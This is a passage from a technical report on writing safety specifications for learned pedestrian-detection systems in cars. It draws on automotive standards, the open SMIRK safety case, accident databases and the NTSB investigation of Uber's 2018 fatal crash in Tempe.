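# Using accident records and hazard analysis to specify safe behaviour for learned perception systems

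## What has to be specified for a learned perception system?

A learned perception system is software trained on examples to turn sensor data into descriptions of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 40 m ahead". Cars use such systems for emergency braking, lane keeping and automated driving. A camera, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supplies the raw data, the perception system reports what is there, and other software decides whether to brake or steer. A wrong report can lead to an injury even when every part of the car works as designed.

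Developers who want to rely on a learned perception system for safety have to write a specification of where people may use it, what it must detect there and how often it may fail. Most published work on how to do this concerns road vehicles, and a pedestrian detector illustrates the difficulty of writing such a specification.

### Training examples in place of a rule

Programmers write ordinary software to meet a written specification, and a reviewer can check the code against it. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian in images from a forward-facing camera, because it would have to define what counts as a person in an image. A child in a red raincoat at noon and a man in a dark coat at dusk share almost no pixel values. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the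 US scientific advisory body, notes that it is unclear how one would formally specify even the presence of a car.

So developers collect images and pay people, called annotators, to draw the boxes by hand. Training adjusts the network until its boxes resemble theirs. The annotated images replace the written rule, and the National Academies therefore treat the set of training examples as the component's specification.

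A training set is always an incomplete specification, since no team can collect every possible image. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network will interpolate sensibly between its training examples. This assumption can fail when the images omit some of the conditions in which the car will drive, training favours common cases over rare ones, annotators make mistakes, or the network learns an accidental pattern. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector could similarly come to depend on the stripes of a crossing, and a test on images from the same streets would not expose the problem.

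### Why "detect all pedestrians" is not a usable requirement

The word "pedestrian" leaves open who counts as one. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotation teams worked with definitions so vague that it was unclear whether a construction worker was a pedestrian. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch give the example of electric scooters. Many datasets contain none, so a detector would generally classify the riders as pedestrians, although they move much faster than people on foot.

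The word "all" in the requirement is also a problem. A distant person may cover only a few pixels, and a person hidden behind a parked van covers none. No camera could meet this requirement, so developers cannot build to it and testers cannot use it to check the system.

A detector makes two kinds of error. It can miss an object that is there (a missed detection) or report one that is not (a false detection). Engineers measure the first with recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports, and the second with precision, the share of its reports that are correct. A requirement to "detect all pedestrians" sets no limit on false detections, so a detector that reported a pedestrian at every point of every image would satisfy it. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn et al., 2023) quotes an engineer who asked whether a recall of 100% with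 a precision of 50% would be good enough. Such a detector would find every pedestrian, but half of its reports would be false. An emergency brake that acted on every report would stop the car for shadows, risking a collision with traffic close behind.

A usable requirement could, for example, cover urban roads in daylight at speeds up to 50 km/h. The detector would have to report any standing or walking person who is at least half visible and 10 to 50 m ahead, while staying below a stated number of misses per thousand encounters and of false reports per hour. These figures are only illustrative, and a real specification would need to justify each one.

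### From harm to data

The reasons come from a chain that starts with the injury to be prevented and ends with the images to be collected. The second link is the hazard, a state of the whole system that can lead to harm.

| Link | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Harm | The car strikes a person who is crossing at night |
| Hazard | The car fails to brake for a person ahead |
| Perception failure | The detector misses a person in dark clothing until it is too late to stop |
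| Requirement on the model | A limit on such misses, at stated distances and light levels |
| Requirement on the data | A stated number and variety of annotated night images of people in dark clothing |

Two terms describe how a perception failure comes about. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system that works as built, such as a detector's poor performance on dark clothing. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the surroundings that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour, such as an unlit street with a darkly dressed person on it. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a new kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop. A network that has never trained on anything similar fails to recognise the sign, and the car may drive on. But if the network mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, the car stops and no hazard follows. How much an error matters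 to the specification depends on what the car does as a result, so overall accuracy is a poor substitute for tracing how a weakness and a triggering condition lead to hazardous behaviour.

Developers split a requirement on the whole car among its parts. One engineer in the study by Habibullah and colleagues started from a requirement of no more than one collision in a billion hours, then sketched an architecture and divided the requirement among its components. Another described running several algorithms on different sensors in parallel, so that they would be very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. Each detector can then have a much looser requirement than the car, provided that the sensors do not fail together, as a camera and a lidar may in fog.

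*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, all of Qualcomm, 2026) takes one example most of the way from a hazard to a detailed specification. The feature in the example lets a driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard arises when perception places the car on the motorway while it is on a similar road alongside. The car then offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something. From this hazard the paper derives a system requirement that the car use several different kinds of sensing to confirm where it is, and then nine requirements on the learned component and its surroundings. The component must tell permitted from unpermitted roads correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must lose less than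 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 m. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

They offer this as a proof of concept. It shows the form of a derivation, but they do not calculate the figures from the hazard. The units are also unclear. The component produces at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors in that time, and the limit of one makes the percentage redundant. Presumably the percentage applies to single outputs and the hourly limit to sustained mistakes, but this has to be explicit in a specification.

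Developers have a partial method for the last link, from model to data. The National Academies recommend training the component on increasing amounts of data and plotting its accuracy against the amount. Developers can use this learning curve to estimate how many examples they need to reach a target accuracy. The curve does not show how the examples need to vary, so developers must also specify that. The developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system built for research, published a complete chain of this kind.

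### What has happened, what could happen, what is ruled out

Developers fill in the upper links of the chain from three sources, which are easy to run together and which support different conclusions.

Records of accidents, incidents and near misses describe real circumstances that a design team might never have thought of. An accident is an event that caused harm, an incident is any reportable safety event with or without harm, and a near miss is an event that almost caused harm. If somebody has also recorded the exposure (the hours, miles or flights of operation over which the events occurred), a developer can calculate how often they occur. Records do not cover situations that have not yet arisen. For example, a developer could not have learned to plan for electric scooters from accident files that predate them.

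Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards and their causes before they lead to accidents. A team may ask what the car would do if the detector reported a pedestrian two seconds late, or if a person crossed behind a bicycle. The analysis can cover cases missing from accident records, but listing possible cases does not by itself show how often any of them will occur.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and light. Exclusions set out what the system is not for. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, mountain roads are outside the intended use of a car developed for highways. Operating assumptions, which the safety argument takes to be true of the surroundings or the user, have a similar effect. One such assumption is that no pedestrian lies on the road.

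An exclusion is the easiest of the three to write. It immediately reduces what the specification must cover, but it protects people only if something keeps the car out of the excluded conditions, and that often depends on perception too. The National Academies point out that a car that uses a learned component to check for fog or darkness will sometimes get the check wrong and then drive in conditions its developers meant to exclude.

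### The three road-vehicle standards

Three documents from ISO, the international standards body, divide this work. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Developers identify hazards that arise when electronics fail or software contains faults, and set safety goals to address them. The standard assumes that the function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers what that assumption leaves out: functional insufficiencies, the conditions that trigger them, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the developer did not intend but that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour. Developers must identify these, set criteria for the remaining risk, and continue monitoring after release. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards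 to AI components. It calls for safety requirements for the AI system and its datasets, and a project-specific argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It leaves hazard analysis to the other two standards. ISO considered it impossible to give detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk across so many applications, so developers have to justify an error rate themselves.

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are all due to change. The German standards body DIN, on its project page *Road vehicles*, dates the existing edition of ISO 26262's third part to December 2018. The vocabulary for the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was still a working draft in March 2026. The certification company UL Solutions did not expect the new edition before 2027, according to its blog post *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024). ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800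 are both in their first editions. ISO lists ISO 21448 as "to be revised" and gave ISO/PAS 8800 the same status in February 2026.

The safety requirements for the hands-off feature depend on which standard a team applies. Under ISO 26262, developers rate a hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver can control it. Abbaspour and colleagues judged that wrongly offering the feature would have medium severity and low probability, and that the driver could normally cope. That combination is rated "quality management", below the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, so a team that used only ISO 26262 would write no safety requirement for the perception component. ISO 21448 would still require the team to assess the remaining risk, because the event can injure someone and is not controllable in general.

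### What practitioners found hard to specify

Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022, recruiting through open calls to the Swedish car industry and their own contacts. The most common topic, raised by about 90% of participants, was how to break a requirement on the car down into requirements on its parts. The usual method stopped working at the learned components. One engineer could estimate from the function what accuracy the system needed, but could not say how precisely annotators had to draw bounding boxes without knowing how the software used them. That answer had to pass through several teams, and information was lost along the way. Some clients sent clear accuracy targets that were impossible to meet with the data they supplied.

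Participants relied on operational design domains (ODDs) and scenarios because they could start working with these before they had a full set of requirements. A scenario is a specific course of driving under specific conditions, and one ODD contains many. Engineers use the ODD to decide what data to collect. They sort their images by its categories and collect more for any category, such as night or snow, that has few images or on which the model does badly. Scenarios let a team start from rough expectations and refine them by watching what the car does in simulation or on the road. One participant thought it impossible to capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle by breaking down written requirements in the classical way, and expected to discover the desired behaviour through testing.

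This is a reasonable response, and the National Academies call scenario-driven development promising, partly because it lets developers require a lower error rate in the scenarios where mistakes do the most harm. But developers still have to define what the scenarios should cover. Another participant wondered whether coverage of child pedestrians should be defined by their size in the image, the conditions around them, or the variety of children. Rare situations are the hardest to include because they seldom appear in collected data and are dangerous to stage.

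The study is limited because its percentages show how many participants raised a topic, not how badly it hurt a project, and because confidentiality kept participants from disclosing their numerical targets. Three of its authors also worked for companies in the field.

Later interviews mostly confirm the earlier study's findings. Saeeda and colleagues spoke to 20 people at six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. Gaps in the coverage of rare cases came up in 16 of 19 interviews, and one interviewee thought it contradictory to ask for annotation guidelines that were both concise and complete. Limited money and time made these problems worse. One team had cut its manual checks from 10% of annotations to 5%, and others skipped rare cases to meet quotas. The two studies are not independent, because two researchers worked on both and both drew on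 the European car industry.

Saeeda and Abraham (2026) describe a different problem in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. From interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, they conclude that written requirements fall out of date as teams retrain models and change sensors, until they no longer describe what the system does. The quoted remarks show that technology and test rules keep changing, but they are weaker evidence that the documents lag behind, which is largely the researchers' interpretation of the transcripts. A head of research at a supplier, interviewed for the 2025 study, gave a more concrete example, in which the team could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Saeeda and colleagues report a remedy, which is to record the version of the guidelines that annotators followed for every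 batch of images.

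## What does a complete specification look like in one published case?

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies built it in a two-year project so that they could publish everything about it. They released the code, 185 GB of annotated images and the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues said they believed this was the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system.

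The team followed a University of York method, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the stages together produce 34 documents. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so developers must get the safety requirements for the whole car, including the level of acceptable risk, from elsewhere. On SMIRK's project page, RISE likewise assumes that everything around the learned component complies with ISO 26262. It also prohibits the use of SMIRK in a real vehicle.

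### Scope: two hazards

In the first stage, developers decide which of the car's safety requirements depend on the learned component. SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision, assuming constant speed and direction. When this falls below 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training images. If the detection also passes a final check against simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes with full force.

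The requirement on the whole car is to brake automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a workshop with people from every organisation in the project, the team identified two hazards:

- **Missed pedestrian.** The car fails to brake for a person. The team rated the severity very high, with a high risk of death, and the controllability high, because the driver can still brake.
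- **Ghost braking.** The car brakes when it should not. The team rated the severity high, since this can also kill, and the controllability very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

Borg and colleagues report no rating for how often each situation occurs, so their analysis does not assign either hazard an ISO 26262 safety level. Rating a missed pedestrian as highly controllable is also debatable, because an emergency brake matters most when the driver has failed to react. One argument for the rating is that a driver whose emergency brake fails to detect a pedestrian is usually no worse off than a driver without one, whereas ghost braking creates a new danger.

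### Requirements on the model

The second stage turns the hazards into two requirements on the model. It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is under 4 seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The latter requirement does not cover every case of ghost braking, since a life-size picture of a person on a hoarding would resemble the training data and could still stop the car.

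The team then set six measurable requirements for pedestrians on or near the road:

- identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%
- miss no more than 7% of them within 50 m
- make false detections in no more than 0.1% of images, or one in a thousand, within 80 m
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss no pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image
- place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position
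- process at least 10 images a second.

The limit on sequences is the strictest of the three limits on misses. If a detector missed 7% of pedestrians at random, it would miss the same person at least twice in about 4% of five-image sequences, but the requirement allows only 1%. Real misses also tend to cluster, because whatever hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next.

Four more requirements concern robustness. The model must perform throughout the ODD and identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. The team added the size and appearance requirements after a formal inspection, in which reviewers read the specification separately and then compared findings. The hazard workshop had not produced either, although a small child is an obvious example of why both are needed.

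### Operating conditions and exclusions

SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear markings and a gravel shoulder. The sky is clear and the sun is overhead. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case. That is a sensible reason for a research project, but it has nothing to do with where pedestrians are at risk. The AMLAS guidance contains an example requirement to identify a person in any pose. The SMIRK team narrowed this to upright poses without giving a reason, so SMIRK is not designed to detect somebody sitting or lying on the road.

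Little in the design would keep SMIRK within its ODD. The team first gave the anomaly detector the whole camera image, and it showed promise at noticing nightfall or heavy fog. But it could not pick out unfamiliar objects because they took up too little of the image. The team then had the detector examine only the area around each detected object, and describes no other check for darkness or fog.

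### Where the numbers came from

| Requirement | Source given by the team |
|---|---|
| Time to collision under 4 s | An earlier research system, checked against braking distances |
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in AMLAS, checked in simulation |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | "Inspired by" a 2019 paper |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image | The same 2019 paper |
| At most one miss in five images | An earlier pedestrian-crossing example |
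| Position within 50 cm | The same pedestrian-crossing example |
| 10 images a second | Faster processing would barely shorten the braking distance |

The SMIRK team took the 4 seconds from PeVi, a pedestrian detection system that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues studied in 2016 and whose architecture the team also copied. The team calculated braking distances at different speeds and found 4 seconds adequate. The figure may explain the 80 m, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in 4 seconds, but the team does not make that connection.

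The 93% figure has a weaker basis. Hawkins and colleagues give an accuracy of "at least 0.93" as an example of a performance requirement, and they say their examples are meant only to clarify the guidance. Borg and colleagues adopted the figure and validated it, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests. Such tests can show that the model reaches 93% and that the simulated car then brakes in time, but not that the remaining 7% is acceptable, which would require deriving the figure from a tolerable level of risk.

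Missing at most 7% of people is the same as detecting at least 93%, so this limit repeats the 80 m requirement at 50 m. The team credits it, along with the limit on false detections, to a 2019 paper led by Jens Henriksson, who is also second author on the SMIRK paper. The team does not explain why the detector may miss as large a share of people at 50 m as at 80 m, even though the car has less time to stop at 50 m.

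The crossing example comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which considers a self-driving car approaching an urban crossing at 60 km/h with a camera taking 30 images a second. The paper allows one miss in five images because the next component in the car would ignore a change that lasted for a single image. SMIRK processes only 10 images a second and travels at up to 70 km/h. The car in the crossing example travels about half a metre during a single missed image, while SMIRK can travel almost 2 m, so the same ratio is a looser requirement in SMIRK. The paper justifies the 50 cm only by an assessment that it left a sufficient safety margin.

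Their example also requires the car to detect pedestrians from 50 m, which may be the source of SMIRK's 50 m distance. They assume that the car loses 20 km/h each second and conclude that it needs about 50 m to stop from 60 km/h. At that rate it would stop in 3 seconds and, if it slowed steadily, travel 25 m. It would travel 50 m in that time if it did not slow at all. The figure therefore contains either an error or an unstated allowance for delay. Either way, the longer distance is on the safe side, but anyone who reuses it also reuses an unexplained doubling of the stopping distance.

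### Data, and the one use of accident figures

In the third stage, the team required the images to be relevant to the ODD, complete, balanced and accurately annotated. For example, the images had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m, and no annotated box could be more than 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain the person.

The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures: three women, three men in ordinary clothes, a male construction worker and a boy. The team scripted 616 scenarios for each figure, varying its speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to represent objects for which the car should not brake. The team trained the model on two men, one woman and the cylinder, and kept the other figures and shapes for testing. The training images therefore contained no child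 and no construction worker.

Borg and colleagues state that they analysed this catalogue as an alternative to considering accident statistics. They did use accident figures once, to check the balance of ages and sexes. A 2014 report from the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency gave them each group's share of the population, of pedestrian accidents and of fatal ones:

| Group | Population | Accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK data |
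|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men aged 20 and over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women aged 20 and over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

The team says it designed the data to resemble fatal accidents and then raised the share of women for fairness. But using each of the eight catalogue figures equally often would give exactly the same shares, since one is a child, four are men and three are women. The accident statistics can therefore have influenced little beyond the decision to accept that mixture. If the team had matched all accidents rather than fatal ones, children and young people would have needed more than twice their share of the images.

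The team cites no accident record for the hazards, the numerical limits or the ODD, although AMLAS would have allowed it to do so. Hawkins and colleagues list possible sources for deciding what risk is acceptable, including comparison with an existing system, established standards and lessons from the failures of similar systems.

### Training and verification

In the fourth stage, the team trained the detector and chose a confidence threshold, the score above which the software treats an object as a pedestrian. They set it at 0.448 to keep false detections within the 0.1% limit on data held back from training. On the internal test images, which included new objects such as cones and spheres, the rate rose to 0.42%. It fell below the limit only with the anomaly detector, which reduced it to 0.012%.

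Engineers who had not helped build the model carried out the fifth stage, using 208,884 images of figures and shapes that were new to the model.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
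| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model with its anomaly detector fails the requirement in the last row, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets every requirement. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the engineers tested against a limit of 3% and observed 2.3%. The team does not explain the difference between the two limits, which may be a mistake in either document. The project traced its requirements with unusual care but still missed this discrepancy.

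For the first row, the team divided the number of correct detections by the total number of images, including the nearly 4% with no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The complete system found 98% of the actual pedestrians.

The anomaly detector rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. All but 216 of the additional 2,762 misses were of men, and the only man in the verification images was the construction worker. He appears in about a third of the images taken within 50 m, so the system missed him there roughly 9% of the time, above the 7% limit. This is probably because the model had never trained on anyone dressed like him. Borg and colleagues examined the boy separately, as the most difficult case, and found that the system met the limits for him within 80 m, but they did not examine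 the worker separately.

The system with the anomaly detector did even worse on people partly outside the camera's view, missing 22% of them. This group contains only about 1,000 images, so it hardly affects the average, but it includes people just stepping into view from the roadside. A limit on the average miss rate does not protect them, and SMIRK's specification sets no separate limit for them.

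### Deployment in the simulator

For the sixth stage, the team put the model into the simulated car. They selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. They selected 13 scenarios with other objects in the same way, then repeated the tests with small random changes.

SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for an object. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, a person 20 m ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), and the car had hardly slowed when it struck them. In the other, the person started 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before the collision.

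Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking, not to avoid a collision. This is reasonable for a perception component, which cannot shorten the car's stopping distance. But a car can therefore meet the whole specification and still kill someone who appears at short range. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often people appear at such distances, which the SMIRK project did not measure.

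### What the developers learned

Borg and colleagues found that even this very restricted ODD led to a large safety case. They were most concerned about what the simulator left out. On a real road, a camera constantly records bins, signs, animals and shadows, and the detector learns that these are not people. The simulator contained only what the team had put there. The detector learned to tell pedestrians from simple shapes only after the team added images of cylinders to the training data. They consider how to specify such negative examples an open question.

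They also spent a long time agreeing on what counted as an error. Their tests counted a detection as correct if the predicted box and the true box shared at least half of the total area they covered. A box around only the upper half of a real person could therefore count as a false detection, even though braking would be the right response. With the anomaly detector in place, most of the remaining false detections in the verification data were poorly fitting boxes around the distant child. The team therefore used "false positive" for errors in the model's output and "ghost braking" for the car braking when it shouldn't.

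The work was difficult to publish because the companies were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply legal liability. The project went ahead only after the team had removed most traces of who contributed what. Such reluctance may help explain why so few complete safety cases are public. The team expects its requirements to carry over to real cars, with the data and deployment work needing the most change, but it has not tested this systematically.

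### Three questions that SMIRK leaves open

AMLAS lets developers assume that the safety requirements they start from are correct, provided they state the assumption and justify it elsewhere. To justify it, a team building a real emergency brake would need to know where to look for hazards that people in a workshop might not think of. It would also need a source for its error limits other than somebody else's example, and better reasons for excluding any conditions or people than making the safety case possible to finish.

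## What do accident and incident databases record, and what do they leave out?

Governments and researchers built most accident databases to count casualties and judge whether safety measures work. A developer can also search them for hazards that people in a hazard analysis workshop might miss. How useful the search is depends on who entered the cases, how serious an event had to be for inclusion, and which details the form covered.

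### Who enters a case, and at what threshold

Police create most road accident records in Europe. Each country collects them under its own rules, and the European Commission pools them in a database called CARE. According to the Commission's *Reference metadata on methodology and quality* (2021), CARE covers accidents on public roads that involve at least one vehicle and kill or injure someone. A death counts if it occurs within 30 days of the accident. Six countries supplement their police data with hospital data.

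CARE has 77 harmonised variables, according to the National Technical University of Athens' *European Data Sources*. The European Commission's *Common Accident Data Set* (2023), which defines the common format, has fields for weather, light, road surface, speed limit, type of vehicle and manoeuvre. It also has fields for people's age, injuries and alcohol level, and for whether a device distracted them. The Commission added a category for motorised micro-mobility devices, which would include electric scooters, only in June 2021, so anyone searching for earlier scooter accidents would have to guess how each country had filed them. CARE also does not let its users retrieve individual accidents, so a developer can count pedestrian accidents in the dark but cannot look up what happened in any one.

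In-depth accident databases hold far fewer cases but describe each in far more detail. The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), run by the federal highway research institute and a car industry research association, covers injury accidents around Hannover and Dresden. It records more than 2,500 parameters per crash, including the vehicles' paths and the injuries of everyone involved, according to *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025).

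GIDAS teams work in shifts and choose accidents by when they are reported, not by how interesting they look. According to *Expansion of GIDAS Sample Data*, a team takes the first injury accident reported in its shift and spends about an hour at the scene. When it is ready again, it takes the most recently reported accident. The goal is 1,000 cases a year in each region. Even so, according to *Statistical and methodological foundations of the GIDAS accident survey system*, the sample contains too many fatal and serious accidents relative to slight ones. Anyone who wants national figures therefore has to weight the cases.

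The US equivalent is the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), a nationally representative sample of crashes after which at least one light vehicle needed towing. Investigators examine the vehicles and the site and, when available, collect data from the event data recorder, a device in the car that stores measurements such as speed from the last few seconds before a crash. *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024) combines CISS and GIDAS with the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study. Between 2010 and 2013, SHRP2 researchers fitted more than 3,300 American cars with cameras and other instruments and recorded their owners' ordinary driving. Software then searched the trips for unusual events, and people sorted these by severity. As a result, SHRP2 includes near misses but few severe crashes.

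Aviation gathers many more reports of events that harmed nobody. In aviation, "incident" does not cover every reportable event. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly put it out and an accident if it burns them. Wei and Heim (2025) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and other staff. They explain that systems meant for learning usually stay separate from systems meant for punishment, because people who fear a fine don't report events.

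The AI Incident Database covers AI systems of every kind and relies on press coverage and other third-party reports. Its editors accept alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, so they included Uber's automated cars running red lights. By 2024 they had collected more than 750 incidents from over 3,000 reports (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). These reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell one vehicle crash from another. A car that brakes for no reason on a motorway and a car that misreads a stop sign need different remedies, but a news story may report only that an automated car crashed. Developers can use the database to learn that a kind of failure happens, but not how often.

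| Record | Who enters a case | Threshold | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| National police statistics | Police | Set by each country | Place, conditions, vehicles, people |
| CARE | National authorities, mainly from police data | Death or injury | 77 harmonised variables |
| GIDAS | Research teams at the scene | Injury | Over 2,500 parameters, reconstructed paths |
| CISS | Crash investigators | A light vehicle towed away | Site and vehicle examination, some recorder data |
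| SHRP2 | Researchers, from instrumented cars | Near miss | Video and vehicle data |
| US voluntary aviation reports | Aviation staff | Safety events, with or without harm | Accounts from the people involved |
| AI Incident Database | Editors, from published reports | Alleged harm or near harm | Summaries, links and classifications |

Manufacturers' mandatory reports on automated vehicles are a separate source, available only once the vehicles are on the road.

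### The GIDAS pre-crash matrix

A developer of an emergency braking system needs to know how the car and the other road user moved before they collided. For many GIDAS cases, this information is available in a format called the pre-crash matrix, which gives each participant's path for up to five seconds before the impact, the road layout, and anything that may have blocked the view. A simulator can load the file and replay the accident with a different car in place of the original.

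Wu and colleagues note that the paths are reconstructed from evidence at the accident site and from eyewitnesses, and that the driver's detailed behaviour remains unknown. The file gives values a hundred times a second, but this fine time step cannot add information that investigators did not have. If a driver noticed a cyclist, hesitated and then braked, the reconstruction may show the braking but not the hesitation.

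An accident file also lacks the image that a camera behind the windscreen would have recorded, even if it gives the positions of a cyclist 30 m ahead and a parked van to the right. That image matters because a learned detector may find a cyclist in one image and miss the same cyclist a moment later when a shadow falls across the road.

A study by Zimmermann and colleagues at the supplier Bosch shows how engineers work around this. To find out whether radio messages between vehicles could help a car brake for something its own sensors could not see, they replayed 925 GIDAS crashes in which the front of a car hit the side of another car or a bicycle. They modelled the car's camera as a cone 100 degrees wide and 120 m long, and added a delay of 200 milliseconds for detection and classification. They based the angle and the delay on discussions with experts.

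This is a sensible way to compare braking systems, because the cone accounts for whether a building or parked vehicle blocks the view. But it leaves out most of what a specification for a learned detector has to cover, such as how much harder it is to detect a dark bicycle on an unlit road than a white car at noon.

### One death, as a database row and as an investigation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

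If an official had entered the crash using the European fields, the row would show a dark road with street lighting, a dry surface, a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h) and a pedestrian killed away from a junction. It would also show that the pedestrian had tested positive for drugs and that a device had distracted the driver. These entries would all be accurate, but they would make the crash look like an ordinary case of a driver using a phone.

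The investigators had much more to work with, because the car had recorded its own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
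| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time, and the system reported no sensor fault. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the problem came from how it used the classifications it did make. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Every time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

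When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. By then the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h).

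The timeline also shows that the car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 m from the point of impact. At its speed, it needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. A requirement to detect pedestrians from further away would therefore not have fixed the problem.

A developer would write different specifications from the database row and from the investigation. The row might lead them to require that the system detect pedestrians on lit roads at night. With the timeline, they might require that the training data include people pushing bicycles, and that the software keep an object's movement history when its classification changes. Uber made this change to its software after the crash.

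Even after a full investigation, a database entry that copies only the probable cause can leave out a perception failure. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It covered the perception system's classification errors in a separate finding on Uber's handling of known limitations.

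Investigations on this scale are slow and depend on the company's help. The NTSB took 20 months to adopt its report. The group that examined the software for the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* included one representative each from Uber and Volvo, the car's manufacturer. Uber supplied the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had picked up.

### Events that never reach a database

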